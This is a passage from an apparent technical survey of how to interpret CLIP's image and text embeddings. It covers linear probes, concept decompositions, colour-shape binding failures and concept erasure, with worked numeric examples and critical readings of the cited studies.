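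Even a simple probe can score highly on a control if the features clearly identify each word, because it can then look up the word's random tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the paper's own probe scored 74.48% on such a control, which made it look like the least selective probe, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that the control is an unnatural task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has a single tag in the control, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. Selectivity therefore depends on both the features and the probe, and is most useful for comparing probes on the same features.

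### Untrained encoders and small training sets

An untrained encoder is a useful baseline for probes as well as for clusters, because a linear classifier can find properties such as colour and brightness even in the features of a random network.

This comparison is sensitive to the penalty $\lambda$. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* compares probes on a trained and an untrained DINOv3 by $R^2$, the share of variance explained. With one fixed penalty, $R^2$ was 0.88 for the trained encoder and 0.33 for the untrained one. When cross-validation chose the penalty, the figures were 0.91 and 0.66, which reduced the apparent benefit of training by more than half.

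Using the same penalty strength $\lambda$ for every encoder held back the probes on untrained encoders much more than those on trained ones, because the untrained encoders in the paper had features with 14 to 29 times less total variance. If all the numbers in a feature vector shrink by a factor of $c$, the weights must grow by a factor of $c$ to give the same predictions, and the penalty grows by a factor of $c^2$. Choosing $\lambda$ separately for each encoder avoids this problem.

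Small training sets help because a simple rule usually takes fewer examples to learn than a list of exceptions. Hewitt and Liang found that cutting the number of training sentences made part-of-speech probes more selective with little loss of accuracy. The same cut significantly lowered accuracy on a harder task, finding which word in a sentence each word depends on. Poor results from few examples therefore don't show that a concept can't be read out.

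Reporting accuracy at several training set sizes, as Herzog and Wang do, is more informative than reporting it at one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) turns this into a single number, the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the features. One way to count them is to send the labels in batches and train a probe on all the earlier batches before each new one. Label $y_i$ then takes $-\log_2 p_{y_i}(h_i)$ bits, where $p_{y_i}(h_i)$ is the probability the current probe assigns to that label given the features $h_i$. A concept that a probe learns from a few images takes fewer bits than one that requires thousands, even if both probes end up equally accurate.

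### Unseen combinations of concepts

Leaving some combinations of colour and shape out of a probe's training data tests whether it can still identify the colour in those combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, worked out what properties the features must have for the probe to succeed every time.

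Their theorem covers $k$ yes-or-no concepts, such as red or blue and square or circle, with one feature vector $z_c$ for each of the $2^k$ combinations $c$. A researcher trains linear probes on some of the combinations by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The probes have to meet three conditions:

- Every combination must have a region of the feature space where the probes predict it (divisibility).
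- Whichever valid training set the researcher used, the probes must classify all combinations correctly (transferability).
- Probes from different valid training sets must give the same probabilities (stability).

A valid training set is either any set of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, just over half of them, or one combination together with the $k$ others that differ from it in a single concept. If all three conditions hold, the features must have the form

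$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}$$

with one vector $u_{i,0}$ or $u_{i,1}$ for each concept. The difference $u_{i,1}-u_{i,0}$ must also be at right angles to the corresponding difference for every other concept. Changing red to blue then shifts the features by the same vector whatever the shape, and this vector is perpendicular to the shift from square to circle.

Why right angles matter is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose that an encoder produces these vectors:

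| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Square | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Circle | (-0.8, 1) | (0.2, 1) |

If a blue square is at (0, 0), changing blue to red always adds (1, 0), and changing a square to a circle always adds (-0.8, 1), then a linear probe can separate the colours perfectly. The first number plus 0.8 times the second is 0 for both blue shapes and 1 for both red ones. But if the red circle is missing from the training set, gradient descent converges towards the boundary with the widest margin between the two colours, which is the vertical line at 0.5. The red circle's first number is 0.2, so the probe classifies it as blue. If the circles were at (0, 1) and (1, 1) instead, the four points would form a rectangle, and a probe trained on any three would classify the fourth correctly.

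Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse in the same setting: if the features are sums of perpendicular parts, probes generalise. They show that linear probes can classify $k$ concepts correctly in every combination only if the features have at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each concept has.

The theorem assumes that probes retrained on different combinations agree exactly. Real probes may not, and Uselis and colleagues call this stability an idealisation. CLIP's text vectors come from a text encoder trained once on a huge mixture of captions, so the theorem applies to the zero-shot classifier only by analogy.

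They then measured how closely CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models come to this form, mainly on image collections such as dSprites, which contains simple shapes in systematically varied colours, sizes and positions. After centring the features, they estimated each part $u_{i,j}$ by averaging all images with value $j$ of concept $i$. They kept only the directions that the probes use, rescaled them so that a few large ones wouldn't dominate, and computed

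$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_c\lVert z_c-\sum_i u_{i,c_i}\rVert^2}{\sum_c\lVert z_c\rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 would mean that the features are exactly such sums. The trained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6 and beat the random baseline, which scored between 0.12 and 0.42, on every dataset. The average cosine similarity between the directions of different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for an untrained encoder, so the trained models' directions were closer to perpendicular.

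Probes trained on 10% of the combinations were more accurate on other combinations for models with higher $R^2$. An untrained OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 scored lowest on both measures. This fits the theorem, but a better encoder could improve both scores for other reasons. $R^2$ also leaves out every direction that the probes ignore, so a high score doesn't show how the rest of the embedding is organised.

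### Text vectors as probes

The zero-shot classifier is in effect a linear probe that needs no labelled images. With one prompt per colour, such as "a photo of a red object", it becomes a probe for colour. It can't have memorised the test labels, because it wasn't trained on the dataset.

A low score from a text probe is harder to interpret, because the features may lack the concept or the prompt may point in a poor direction. Uselis and colleagues used trained probes for their main results partly to avoid having to choose prompts, although text probes showed the same trend on the two datasets where they tried them. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* treats the class name's text vector as, in effect, one more example alongside the labelled images. On frozen features from one encoder, this beat the same encoder's zero-shot classifier by 3.3 to 7.6 points, so classifying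 from class names alone evidently leaves readable information unused.

### Sparse sums of word vectors

Text vectors can also describe an image without a list of classes. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, write each image vector as a sum of a few word vectors. Their vocabulary has 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M. They first subtract the average image vector from the image and the average word vector from each word, because of the modality gap, and rescale the results to length 1. With the word vectors as the columns of a matrix $C$, they then look for weights $w$, none of them negative, that minimise

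$$\lVert Cw - z\rVert^2 + 2\lambda\sum_j w_j$$

The penalty pushes most weights to exactly 0, typically leaving 5 to 20 words per image. For photographs of women in CIFAR-100, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common. The researchers checked by eye and found that at least 70 of the 600 images showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partially undressed.

The method works best if CLIP combines concepts by addition. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image. On ImageNet, the combined image's vector was roughly 0.48 times one picture's vector plus 0.45 times the other's. This sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the real vector, which leaves about 42% of the real vector's squared length unexplained. The test supports addition only modestly, since CLIP's image vectors tend to be similar to one another anyway.

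Rebuilding the vector is also weak evidence that the words are the right ones. Bhalla and colleagues' encoder produces vectors of 512 numbers, and if negative weights were allowed, any 512 independent vectors could rebuild every image vector exactly, whatever words they stood for. Even with the restrictions, reconstructions from word vectors were often no closer to the original embeddings than reconstructions from 15,000 random vectors, though they preserved zero-shot accuracy much better. The researchers think CLIP also encodes non-semantic detail that words miss, which would fit the traces of cameras and JPEG compression in its features. But the zero-shot classifier compares images only with text vectors, so a dictionary of text vectors has an advantage in preserving zero-shot accuracy.

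Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, avoid solving a separate problem for each image. They learn one matrix $A$, with a column for each concept, and apply it to both the image vector $u$ and the class's text vector $v$. The new score is

$$(A^\top u)\cdot(A^\top v) = \sum_j (a_j\cdot u)(a_j\cdot v)$$

where $a_j$ is column $j$, so each concept contributes one term. One part of the training loss keeps the columns close to the concepts' text vectors, and the other keeps the class probabilities close to CLIP's. On ImageNet-100 the method scored 68.2%, compared with 69.3% for CLIP and 38.9% for SpLiCE. (These figures are harmonic means of accuracy on classes seen and unseen in training.)

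Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction, because the terms add up exactly to the score. But many different explanations add up to the same score. Replace $A$ with $AR$, where $R$ is any rotation of the concept axes, and

$$(R^\top A^\top u)\cdot(R^\top A^\top v) = u^\top A R R^\top A^\top v = (A^\top u)\cdot(A^\top v)$$

Every prediction stays the same while the concepts' contributions change completely. The concept names have meaning only because part of the loss ties columns to text vectors. When the researchers gave more weight to matching CLIP's probabilities, accuracy rose to CLIP's level, but unrelated concepts appeared among the top ones. Even at the normal setting, the explanation for a cardinal, a red bird, included "a pack of dholes".

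Accuracy and agreement with CLIP can also come apart. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, propose a method named GRACE, which tries to preserve the similarities between images instead of rebuilding each vector exactly. They compared it with SpLiCE and with EXPLAIN-R, which gets its concepts from an outside captioning model. Faithfulness here means how well the rebuilt vectors preserve the predictions of the original ones. The results are for ImageNet with a CLIP ViT-B/32:

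| Vectors | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.9 | |
| SpLiCE | 42.9 | 51.3 |
| EXPLAIN-R | 50.8 | 50.2 |
| GRACE | 48.0 | 60.2 |

EXPLAIN-R is the most accurate of the three but the least faithful. Some of its correct answers may rest on information from the captioning model, so its accuracy doesn't reliably show even what can be read from CLIP's features. GRACE's faithfulness is better evidence, since its concepts come from the CLIP vectors themselves, but it shows only that the rebuilt vectors often keep enough information to produce the same answer. If fur and ears were each enough to identify a cat, a decomposition that kept only the ears could agree with CLIP on every cat, even if CLIP's score depended mostly on fur.

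Bhalla and colleagues also deleted a concept by setting the weights of words for glasses to zero in the representations of celebrity portraits. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender barely moved, from 97% to 96%. This shows that the weights carry the information their words suggest. But the researchers edited rebuilt vectors, which had already lost some of the information in the originals. Subtracting the vector for "glasses" is also bound to lower an image's match with a sentence about glasses.

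Random baselines are as useful here as they are for probes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders, a related method in which a network learns its own dictionary of directions instead of starting from words. In one comparison on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the best autoencoder with some parts frozen at random values explained 7.8% less variance than the fully trained one. It scored 4% to 6% lower on probing and no lower on a test that edits the model's activations. The paper also runs a parallel comparison on CLIP ViT-B/32. If a partly random dictionary can score almost as well as a learned one, high scores alone don't show that the learned directions are the concepts the model uses.

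## Comparing what is readable with what CLIP's matching step uses

CLIP's last step is simple enough that one can calculate what it uses. It compares an image's vector with a few text vectors by dot product, so the text vectors determine which parts of the image's vector affect CLIP's choice of text. If a linear probe reads a concept from some other part, the concept is readable but does not affect that choice.

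### The directions that the prompts compare

Take a fixed set of $C$ prompts with text vectors $v_1, \dots, v_C$. Class $k$ beats class $m$ for an image with vector $u$ if

$$u\cdot v_k - u\cdot v_m = u\cdot(v_k - v_m)$$

is positive. Each difference $v_k - v_m$ is a combination of the $C-1$ vectors $v_2 - v_1, \dots, v_C - v_1$, so all the differences lie in a space of at most $C-1$ dimensions. Split $u$ into a part $u_S$ inside this space and a remainder at right angles to it. The remainder's dot product with every difference is 0, and

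$$u\cdot(v_k - v_m) = u_S\cdot(v_k - v_m)$$

The ranking of the classes therefore depends only on $u_S$. With ten prompts for CIFAR-10's classes, $u_S$ lies in a subspace with at most 9 of the 768 dimensions in ViT-L/14's shared space.

The remainder can still change the classifier's confidence, because CLIP scales each vector to length 1. The larger the remainder, the shorter the $u_S$ part is after scaling. This shrinks all the differences between scores by the same factor, which brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order.

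In the example of cats and dogs, suppose that the text vectors are (0.6, 0, 0.8) for "cat" and (-0.6, 0, 0.8) for "dog". The four kinds of image then get these scores:

| Image | Score with "cat" | Score with "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | 0.399 | 0.279 |
| Drawing of a cat | 0.399 | 0.279 |
| Photograph of a dog | 0.279 | 0.399 |
| Drawing of a dog | 0.279 | 0.399 |

The difference between the prompts is (1.2, 0, 0), so the choice between them depends only on the first number in an image's vector. The second number produces the largest clusters, photographs and drawings, but doesn't affect the choice. At a temperature of 0.07, each cat image gets an 85% probability for "cat". If the encoder doubled a cat image's second number before scaling, the first would shrink from 0.1 to 0.054 and the probability would fall to 72%, but CLIP would still choose "cat".

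A different question can reverse this. If the text vectors are (0, 0.6, 0.8) for "a photograph" and (0, -0.6, 0.8) for "a drawing", the medium determines the answer and the animal has no effect, although the image vectors and their clusters are unchanged.

Real text vectors are unlikely to be exactly at right angles to the medium direction, and even a small lean can change the label. Suppose that "cat" leans slightly towards photographs, at (0.6, 0.1, 0.794), and "dog" towards drawings, at (-0.6, -0.1, 0.794). A drawing of a cat now scores 0.06 higher with "dog" than with "cat", and a photograph of a dog scores 0.06 higher with "cat" than with "dog". The classifier therefore labels every photograph a cat and every drawing a dog. The lean of 0.1 is small compared with the 0.6 along the animal direction, but the images differ nine times as much in medium as in animal, so medium has the larger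 effect on the scores.

A trained probe could avoid this error by using different weights. It also has an offset for each class. The zero-shot classifier has no offsets, as Radford and colleagues note, so it cannot correct for a feature that gives one class a constant advantage.

The argument applies to one set of prompts at a time and is less useful for large sets. ImageNet's 1,000 prompts, for example, have up to 999 independent differences, which is enough to cover all 768 dimensions.

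The argument also covers only the last step, matching. An encoder may need to detect that a picture is a drawing before it can interpret two triangles as ears. The medium would then help determine the first number, even though the matching step ignores the second. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) compares recognition within images with transfer between images and text at different depths of CLIP. Image-only scores rise steeply from 40% of the way through the network, while transfer rises noticeably only after 90%. Much of recognition evidently happens in layers that the argument doesn't cover.

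### Which colour belongs to which object

Binding is a clear case of information that is readable but unused. When CLIP chooses between the prompts "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere", the choice depends on a single direction, the difference between the two text vectors.

In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this choice on computer-generated scenes with two objects. A bag of words lists the words in a text without their order or structure, so the two captions above have the same bag of words. One dataset, CLEVR, has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. The other two, PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE, show animals. In PUG:SPAR, an animal's colour or texture depends on whether it stands on the left or the right. A probe could exploit that link, so the researchers made PUG:SPARE without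 it.

They then trained a linear probe on the frozen image embeddings for each kind of object. The probe for cubes, for example, had to predict the cube's colour whatever else was in the scene. They did the same with the text embeddings of the captions. The last column gives CLIP's accuracy at choosing the caption after they added one linear map on the text side. All results are for ViT-L/14.

| Dataset | CLIP picks the right caption | Probe on images | Probe on text | Right caption with linear map |
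|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Guessing would pick the right caption half the time, so CLIP barely beats guessing, although a linear classifier can read the answer from either embedding. The paper's table of test results gives slightly different figures for CLIP: 0.58, 0.53 and 0.50.

Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes with random guessing, which scores 0.12 on CLEVR. This baseline is too easy to beat, because an embedding that encoded the two colours without linking them to objects would let a probe guess between two colours instead of eight. That probe would score about 0.56, because the two objects have the same colour in one combination out of eight.

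The researchers built a better baseline by training encoders from scratch to recognise which colours are present but ignore which object has each one. Probes on these encoders scored 0.66 on CLEVR images, far below CLIP's 0.96. On text they scored 0.85, which makes the perfect score on CLIP's text embeddings less impressive.

The information becomes harder to read as the number of objects in a scene grows. On CLEVR, accuracy on images fell from about 0.9 to around 0.6, while accuracy on text stayed above 0.8. Larger scenes are also a stricter test, because they can contain several cubes and the probe has to predict all their colours.

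Koishigarina and colleagues also tried a search task, in which a classifier has to tell whether a scene of green spheres and red cubes also contains one red sphere. Linear classifiers on the image embeddings were right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while zero-shot classification stayed at chance. In principle, a classifier could solve this task from exact counts, without binding. A red sphere counts as both a red object and a sphere, so in a scene of 20 objects the two counts sum to 21 instead of 20. CLIP seems unlikely to count that precisely in crowded scenes, but the colour probes are still cleaner evidence.

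### One linear map

Both embeddings can contain the answer while their dot product misses it, if images and captions store the difference along different axes. Suppose that images of the two scenes have the vectors (0.2, 0, 0.98) and (-0.2, 0, 0.98), and that their captions have (0, 0.2, 0.98) and (0, -0.2, 0.98). A probe on images can tell the scenes apart by the first number, and a probe on text can do so by the second, but every image scores 0.96 with both captions. Moving the captions' second number into the first position raises each image's score with the correct caption to 1.00 and lowers its score with the wrong one to 0.92.

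Koishigarina and colleagues did this with a learned matrix $A$ that changes the score from $u\cdot v$ to $u\cdot Av$. They kept both encoders frozen and trained only $A$, using CLIP's usual contrastive loss with swapped captions as extra wrong answers. The map raised accuracy at choosing between two captions. It also improved retrieval on PUG:SPARE, where the share of cases in which the right caption ranked first among all captions rose from 6% to 90%. On CLEVR, it raised the cosine similarity between the image probes' weights and the text probes' weights from 0.20 to 0.75.

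These results suggest that images and captions encode binding in different directions, as the researchers argue. But it would be going too far to say that only the text encoder is at fault, since

$$u\cdot(Av) = (A^\top u)\cdot v$$

and the same correction can go on either side. When the researchers trained the map on the image side instead, it worked about as well.

The gains on real photographs are harder to interpret. With a smaller CLIP and a map trained on captioned photographs, accuracy on one test of word order rose from 0.48 to 0.81. The wrong captions in that test are shuffled, and some are nonsense, such as "a dirt with a small road on a red moped on a helmet man". The new score contains the term $m\cdot Av$, where $m$ is the average image vector. This term depends only on the caption, so a map trained against shuffled captions can learn to give garbled text a low score whatever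 the picture shows. Without shuffled captions in training, accuracy on this test was 0.32.

The SugarCrepe benchmark is more informative because its wrong captions are fluent and sensible. On its swapped captions, the map raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.74, or to 0.69 when the training data had no shuffled captions. Text quality alone can't explain the results on CLEVR either, because both captions have the same form and each would be right for some other image.

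Training the map on the photographs also reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, from 56% to 46%. And the map doesn't extend to coloured shapes missing from its training. The probes have the same limitation, since a probe can't learn to answer "brown" for cubes without seeing a brown cube. In the main CLEVR experiment, every coloured shape in the test scenes can also appear in training, although in a different pair. When Koishigarina and colleagues held out some coloured shapes altogether, using a dataset from earlier researchers, the map scored 1.29%, compared with 94.3% on the same kind of scenes with every coloured shape in training. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) likewise describes the gains of such methods as brittle on unseen combinations.

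### A separate vector for each coloured shape

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, tried to explain why the two encoders don't agree. They found that a scene's embedding is roughly the sum of one vector for each object. On PUG:SPARE, such sums explained up to 84% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings, compared with 53% for an untrained encoder. On CLEVR, subtracting one object's vector and adding another's gave an embedding that behaved like that of the changed scene. This also worked, though less reliably, with vectors from pictures of single objects.

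Whether such a sum preserves binding depends on what the object vectors contain. Write the vector for a red cube as "red" plus "cube" plus a leftover $e$ that belongs to that combination alone. The red, blue, cube and sphere parts are the same in both scenes, so the difference between "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" is

$$e_{\text{red cube}} + e_{\text{blue sphere}} - e_{\text{blue cube}} - e_{\text{red sphere}}$$

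If the leftovers were all zero, the two scenes would have identical embeddings and no probe could tell them apart. In CLIP they are small, but probes can read them. Sums of colour and animal vectors explained up to 71% of the variance on PUG:SPARE, 13 points less than sums of object vectors did. When the researchers subtracted the colour and animal parts from the embeddings, probes could still identify the objects with 85% accuracy.

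The matching step can use the leftovers only if those in the images line up with those in the captions. They might line up for new combinations if both encoders followed a common rule for producing a leftover from a colour and a shape. Uselis and colleagues looked for such a rule by training small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its contents. They tested the networks on scenes containing only coloured objects left out of training. With enough training data, probes could read the individual concepts from the predicted image embeddings more than 80% of the time, but they never identified more than 20% of the objects. This suggests that each combination has its own leftover, and little of it carries over to other combinations. It would also explain why a linear map works for familiar objects and fails for new ones.

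CLIP's training does little to push the encoders toward a common rule. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that a bag-of-words representation is enough to achieve a low CLIP loss. Even a large batch of internet captions seldom contains both a caption and its swapped version, so the model can usually find the right caption without binding.

Models of this kind can learn binding. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of small encoders on synthetic scenes and tested them on objects that had never appeared in training. The models needed to see about half of the objects to do well on the rest when there were 400 possible objects, but usually only about 30% when there were 2,500 or more. A formula that multiplies the vectors of different concepts together fitted the successful models' embeddings but failed to predict binding in CLIP. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP fails at binding because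 its way of combining concepts into objects is too complex. However, the synthetic scenes were far simpler than web photographs, and the researchers did not test whether simplifying how CLIP combines concepts would improve its matching.

### The case for superposition

Aravindan and colleagues instead blame superposition in the vision encoder, by which they mean neurons that mix several features.

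They made 500 pictures, each with one to five simple shapes, and recorded the activations of 24,576 neurons in ViT-L/14. For each neuron, they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and counted how often each of 16 features appeared: five shapes, six colours and five positions. They divided each count by the total to get the neuron's affinity for that feature. One neuron in the 16th block, for example, responded most to circles, squares and pink. They then kept the 1,000 neurons whose affinities had the lowest entropy, meaning those that respond to the fewest features. This is an odd choice for a study of mixing, because it excludes the neurons that mix the most features.

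For each pair of features, they measured superposition as

$$S(f_1, f_2) = \sum_i \frac{a^{(i)}_{f_1} + a^{(i)}_{f_2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{16} a^{(i)}_{f_j}}$$

where $a^{(i)}_{f}$ is the affinity of neuron $i$ for feature $f$. The affinities of each neuron already add up to 1, so the denominator does nothing, and $S$ is the total affinity for the first feature plus the total for the second. It doesn't measure whether the same neurons respond to both. Take two neurons and ignore the other 14 features:

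| | Affinities of neuron 1 (red, square) | Affinities of neuron 2 (red, square) | $S$ | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron has its own feature | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Both neurons share both features | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 |

The formula gives the same score to a network with no mixing as to one with complete mixing. Multiplying the two affinities for each neuron before summing, as in the last column, would distinguish the two networks. Under the printed formula, a high $S$ means only that the selected neurons respond strongly to one or both features, though the paper's code may differ from that formula.

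Aravindan and colleagues compared $S$ with two measures on the image embeddings: the distance between the average embeddings of the two features, and how often an embedding lay closer to the average of the wrong feature. Pairs with a higher $S$ tended to be closer together and easier to confuse, though the researchers call the correlation weak. The confusion shows only that the embeddings of, say, red things and square things lie close together. The researchers interpret it as binding errors, but a test of binding would have to check whether the model can tell which object is red.

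They also used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to a score. Given a picture of a red square and a green circle and the prompt "a green square", it highlighted both shapes. Like the caption tests, this shows that CLIP fails to bind colors to shapes, but it doesn't show that mixed neurons are the cause.

The study does not vary the amount of superposition to see whether binding improves. The probe results also count against superposition as the explanation. If mixed neurons had destroyed the link between colour and object, no probe could read it from the final embedding of the same ViT-L/14 with 96% accuracy. Superposition might still explain why accuracy falls in crowded scenes, or make it harder to align the two encoders. But for scenes with two objects, the evidence points much more strongly to a problem in how CLIP matches images with text.

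### Prompts that lean towards the background

The small lean that caused all photographs to be classified as cats has real counterparts. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations* (Dai and Joshi, 2024) uses Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Dai and Joshi ran the zero-shot classifier with the prompts "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", then erased the backgrounds and ran it again.

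Blanking out the background raised accuracy for birds on the unusual background and lowered it for water birds on water, with all three CLIP architectures. The bird was the same in both pictures, so CLIP must have been using the background. Blank backgrounds are also unusual and could make the pictures harder to recognise, but that alone should not have raised accuracy for any group.

Dai and Joshi attribute this partly to the text vectors. They collected 800 to 1,000 images of each of several animals and landscapes and compared them with prompts for things the images did not show. The prompt "a photo of a camel" matched images of deserts without camels especially well, and "a photo of a cow" matched pastures without cows. Prompts for landscapes also matched pictures of the associated animals. The effect was weaker for less typical pairs, such as dogs and forests.

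They conclude that associations from the training data contaminate the text vectors. A high dot product alone can't show this, because it is symmetrical. The text vector for "camel" may lean towards deserts, or the image vector for a picture of a desert may lean towards camels, perhaps because captions of desert photographs often mention them. Both have the same effect on the matching step.

Their probe results show that the image vectors at least contain enough information to avoid many such errors. They trained linear classifiers on CLIP features of celebrity portraits to recognise 29 attributes that are unevenly distributed between men and women. For more than 25 of them, accuracy was above 75% even in the worst of the four groups formed by gender and attribute. The training used each person's group label to give extra weight to rare groups, so these figures are close to the best a linear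 classifier could do. A user who only types a prompt instead classifies images with the direction the text encoder produces.

### Concepts active in one modality only

If some concepts occur only in image embeddings and never in text, it seems natural to assume that the matching step ignores them. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that most of the concepts they extracted do occur in only one modality. They trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and another model, AIMv2. The "concepts" are the autoencoder's learned directions $d_i$, each with a weight $z_i$ in a given embedding. For each concept they calculated

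$$\frac{\bar z_i^{\text{image}}}{\bar z_i^{\text{image}} + \bar z_i^{\text{text}}}$$

where the bars mark averages over images and over texts. A score of 1 means that the concept is active only for images, and 0 only for text. In all four models, nearly all the concepts with high average weights were close to one of these extremes. These concepts were not just accidents of training the autoencoder. On SigLIP2, the 512 most active of 4,096 concepts carried about 99% of the total weight, and they were nearly the same from one training run to the next.

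But a concept that is never active for text can still affect the match. Apart from the error in rebuilding the embeddings, an image and a text have the score

$$u\cdot v \approx \sum_i\sum_j z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\, (d_i\cdot d_j)$$

If one concept is active only for pictures of dogs and another only for the word "dog", they still contribute to CLIP's similarity score as long as their directions are not at right angles. Papadimitriou and colleagues look for such pairs with a "bridge score", which is high if two concepts point in similar directions and are often active together in matching images and captions. The bridge score identifies what makes matching pairs similar, but CLIP also has to reject mismatched pairs. Two concepts that are active in every image and every caption could have a high bridge score without helping to distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones.

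In a summary of their work, Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest why so many concepts seem to belong to one modality. The autoencoder keeps only the largest weights for each embedding and sets the rest to zero. If texts score slightly higher than images along a concept's direction, the cut-off can fall between them, and the concept is then active only for text. Yet many of these concept directions barely separate images from text.

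Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, got a different result when they trained an autoencoder with a small penalty that encourages matching images and captions to activate the same concepts. Most concepts were then active for both images and text. A few strong ones remained specific to one modality and behaved much like constant offsets. On CLIP ViT-B/32, this autoencoder explained 84% of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 86% for an ordinary one. The share of single-modality concepts therefore depends partly on how the autoencoder is trained.

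The penalty could have created shared concepts where none exist, so Dhimoïla and colleagues tested it on artificial data with known concepts. The penalty made no difference when images and text had no directions in common. When they shared directions, the ordinary autoencoder recovered the concepts' pattern of activity poorly, with a matching accuracy of 0.29, and the penalty raised this to 0.52.

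They then removed the single-modality concepts from the embeddings of real models. This nearly closed the modality gap and, for most models, hardly changed retrieval. If the image-only, text-only and shared parts of the embeddings are at right angles, only the shared parts contribute to the dot product, so removing the others cannot change a ranking by dot product. But the measure of lost retrieval performance was 0.125 for CLIP ViT-B/32, compared with 0.021 for ViT-L/14 and less than 0.02 for the other four models. In ViT-B/32, some of the concepts that looked specific to one modality evidently contributed to matching images with text.

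## Changing the features to test what the model relies on

CLIP's matching step is simple enough to analyse mathematically, but the layers before it are not. To find out whether a model uses some piece of information, researchers change that information inside the model, leave the rest unchanged, and compare the answers before and after. They may change a direction in the features, the output of one component, a learned feature or a region of the picture.

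### Erasing a direction

Erasure removes a direction from a feature vector. If $a$ is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the edited vector is

$$u' = u - (a\cdot u)\,a$$

Subtracting $BB^\top u$ from $u$ erases a whole subspace when the columns of the matrix $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. CLIP then scales the result back to length 1.

In the example of cats and dogs, the prompts were (0.6, 0, 0.8) for "cat" and (-0.6, 0, 0.8) for "dog". Erasing the medium axis sets the second number of every image vector to 0, and erasing the animal axis sets the first number to 0. For a photograph of a cat, this gives:

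| Axis erased | Image vector | Score with "cat" | Score with "dog" | Distance from a drawing of a cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.1, 0.9, 0.424) | 0.399 | 0.279 | 1.80 |
| Medium | (0.229, 0, 0.973) | 0.916 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Animal | (0, 0.905, 0.426) | 0.341 | 0.341 | 1.81 |

Removing the medium axis puts photographs and drawings of the same animal at the same point, so the two clusters that dominated the plot disappear. Every prediction stays the same, but the probability of "cat" rises from 85% to 98% because scaling the features to length 1 enlarges the remaining components. Removing the animal axis hardly changes the plot, since photographs and drawings stay as far apart as before, but CLIP now scores the two prompts equally for every image.

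The result also depends on the prompts. When "cat" leaned slightly towards photographs and "dog" towards drawings, the classifier labelled every photograph a cat and every drawing a dog. Erasing the medium axis would then change half of the answers, all from wrong to right. Before rescaling, erasure changes the lead of class $k$ over class $m$ by

$$-(a\cdot u)\;a\cdot(v_k - v_m)$$

This is 0 if the prompts don't differ along $a$. One can therefore use the text vectors to work out the effect of an erasure in the final embedding. For an erasure earlier in the encoder, one has to make the edit and run the remaining layers.

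### Finding the direction to erase

Real features don't come with labelled axes. A probe's weights are one candidate for the direction, but after removing them a new probe may still be able to read the concept from other directions. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that prevents this for linear probes. Take a yes-or-no concept, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the average vectors of the two groups, $\mu$ the average of all images and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. The formula, in the general form that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) sets out, then reduces to

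$$u' = u - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(u-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

The fraction measures how far an image lies towards one group, using the same direction as linear discriminant analysis. The formula then moves the image back by that amount along the line between the two averages. Afterwards the groups have the same average, and no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than one that ignores the features. This edit changes the features least of all the edits that achieve this by multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that subtracting a direction is a special case, for features with an average of zero and the same variance in every direction.

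Equal averages can still leave information behind. Suppose that the collection has 150 cat photographs, 50 cat drawings, 50 dog photographs and 150 dog drawings. The LEACE formula for the medium sets the second number to 0, but because photographs are mostly of cats, it also shifts the first:

| | Photographs | Drawings |
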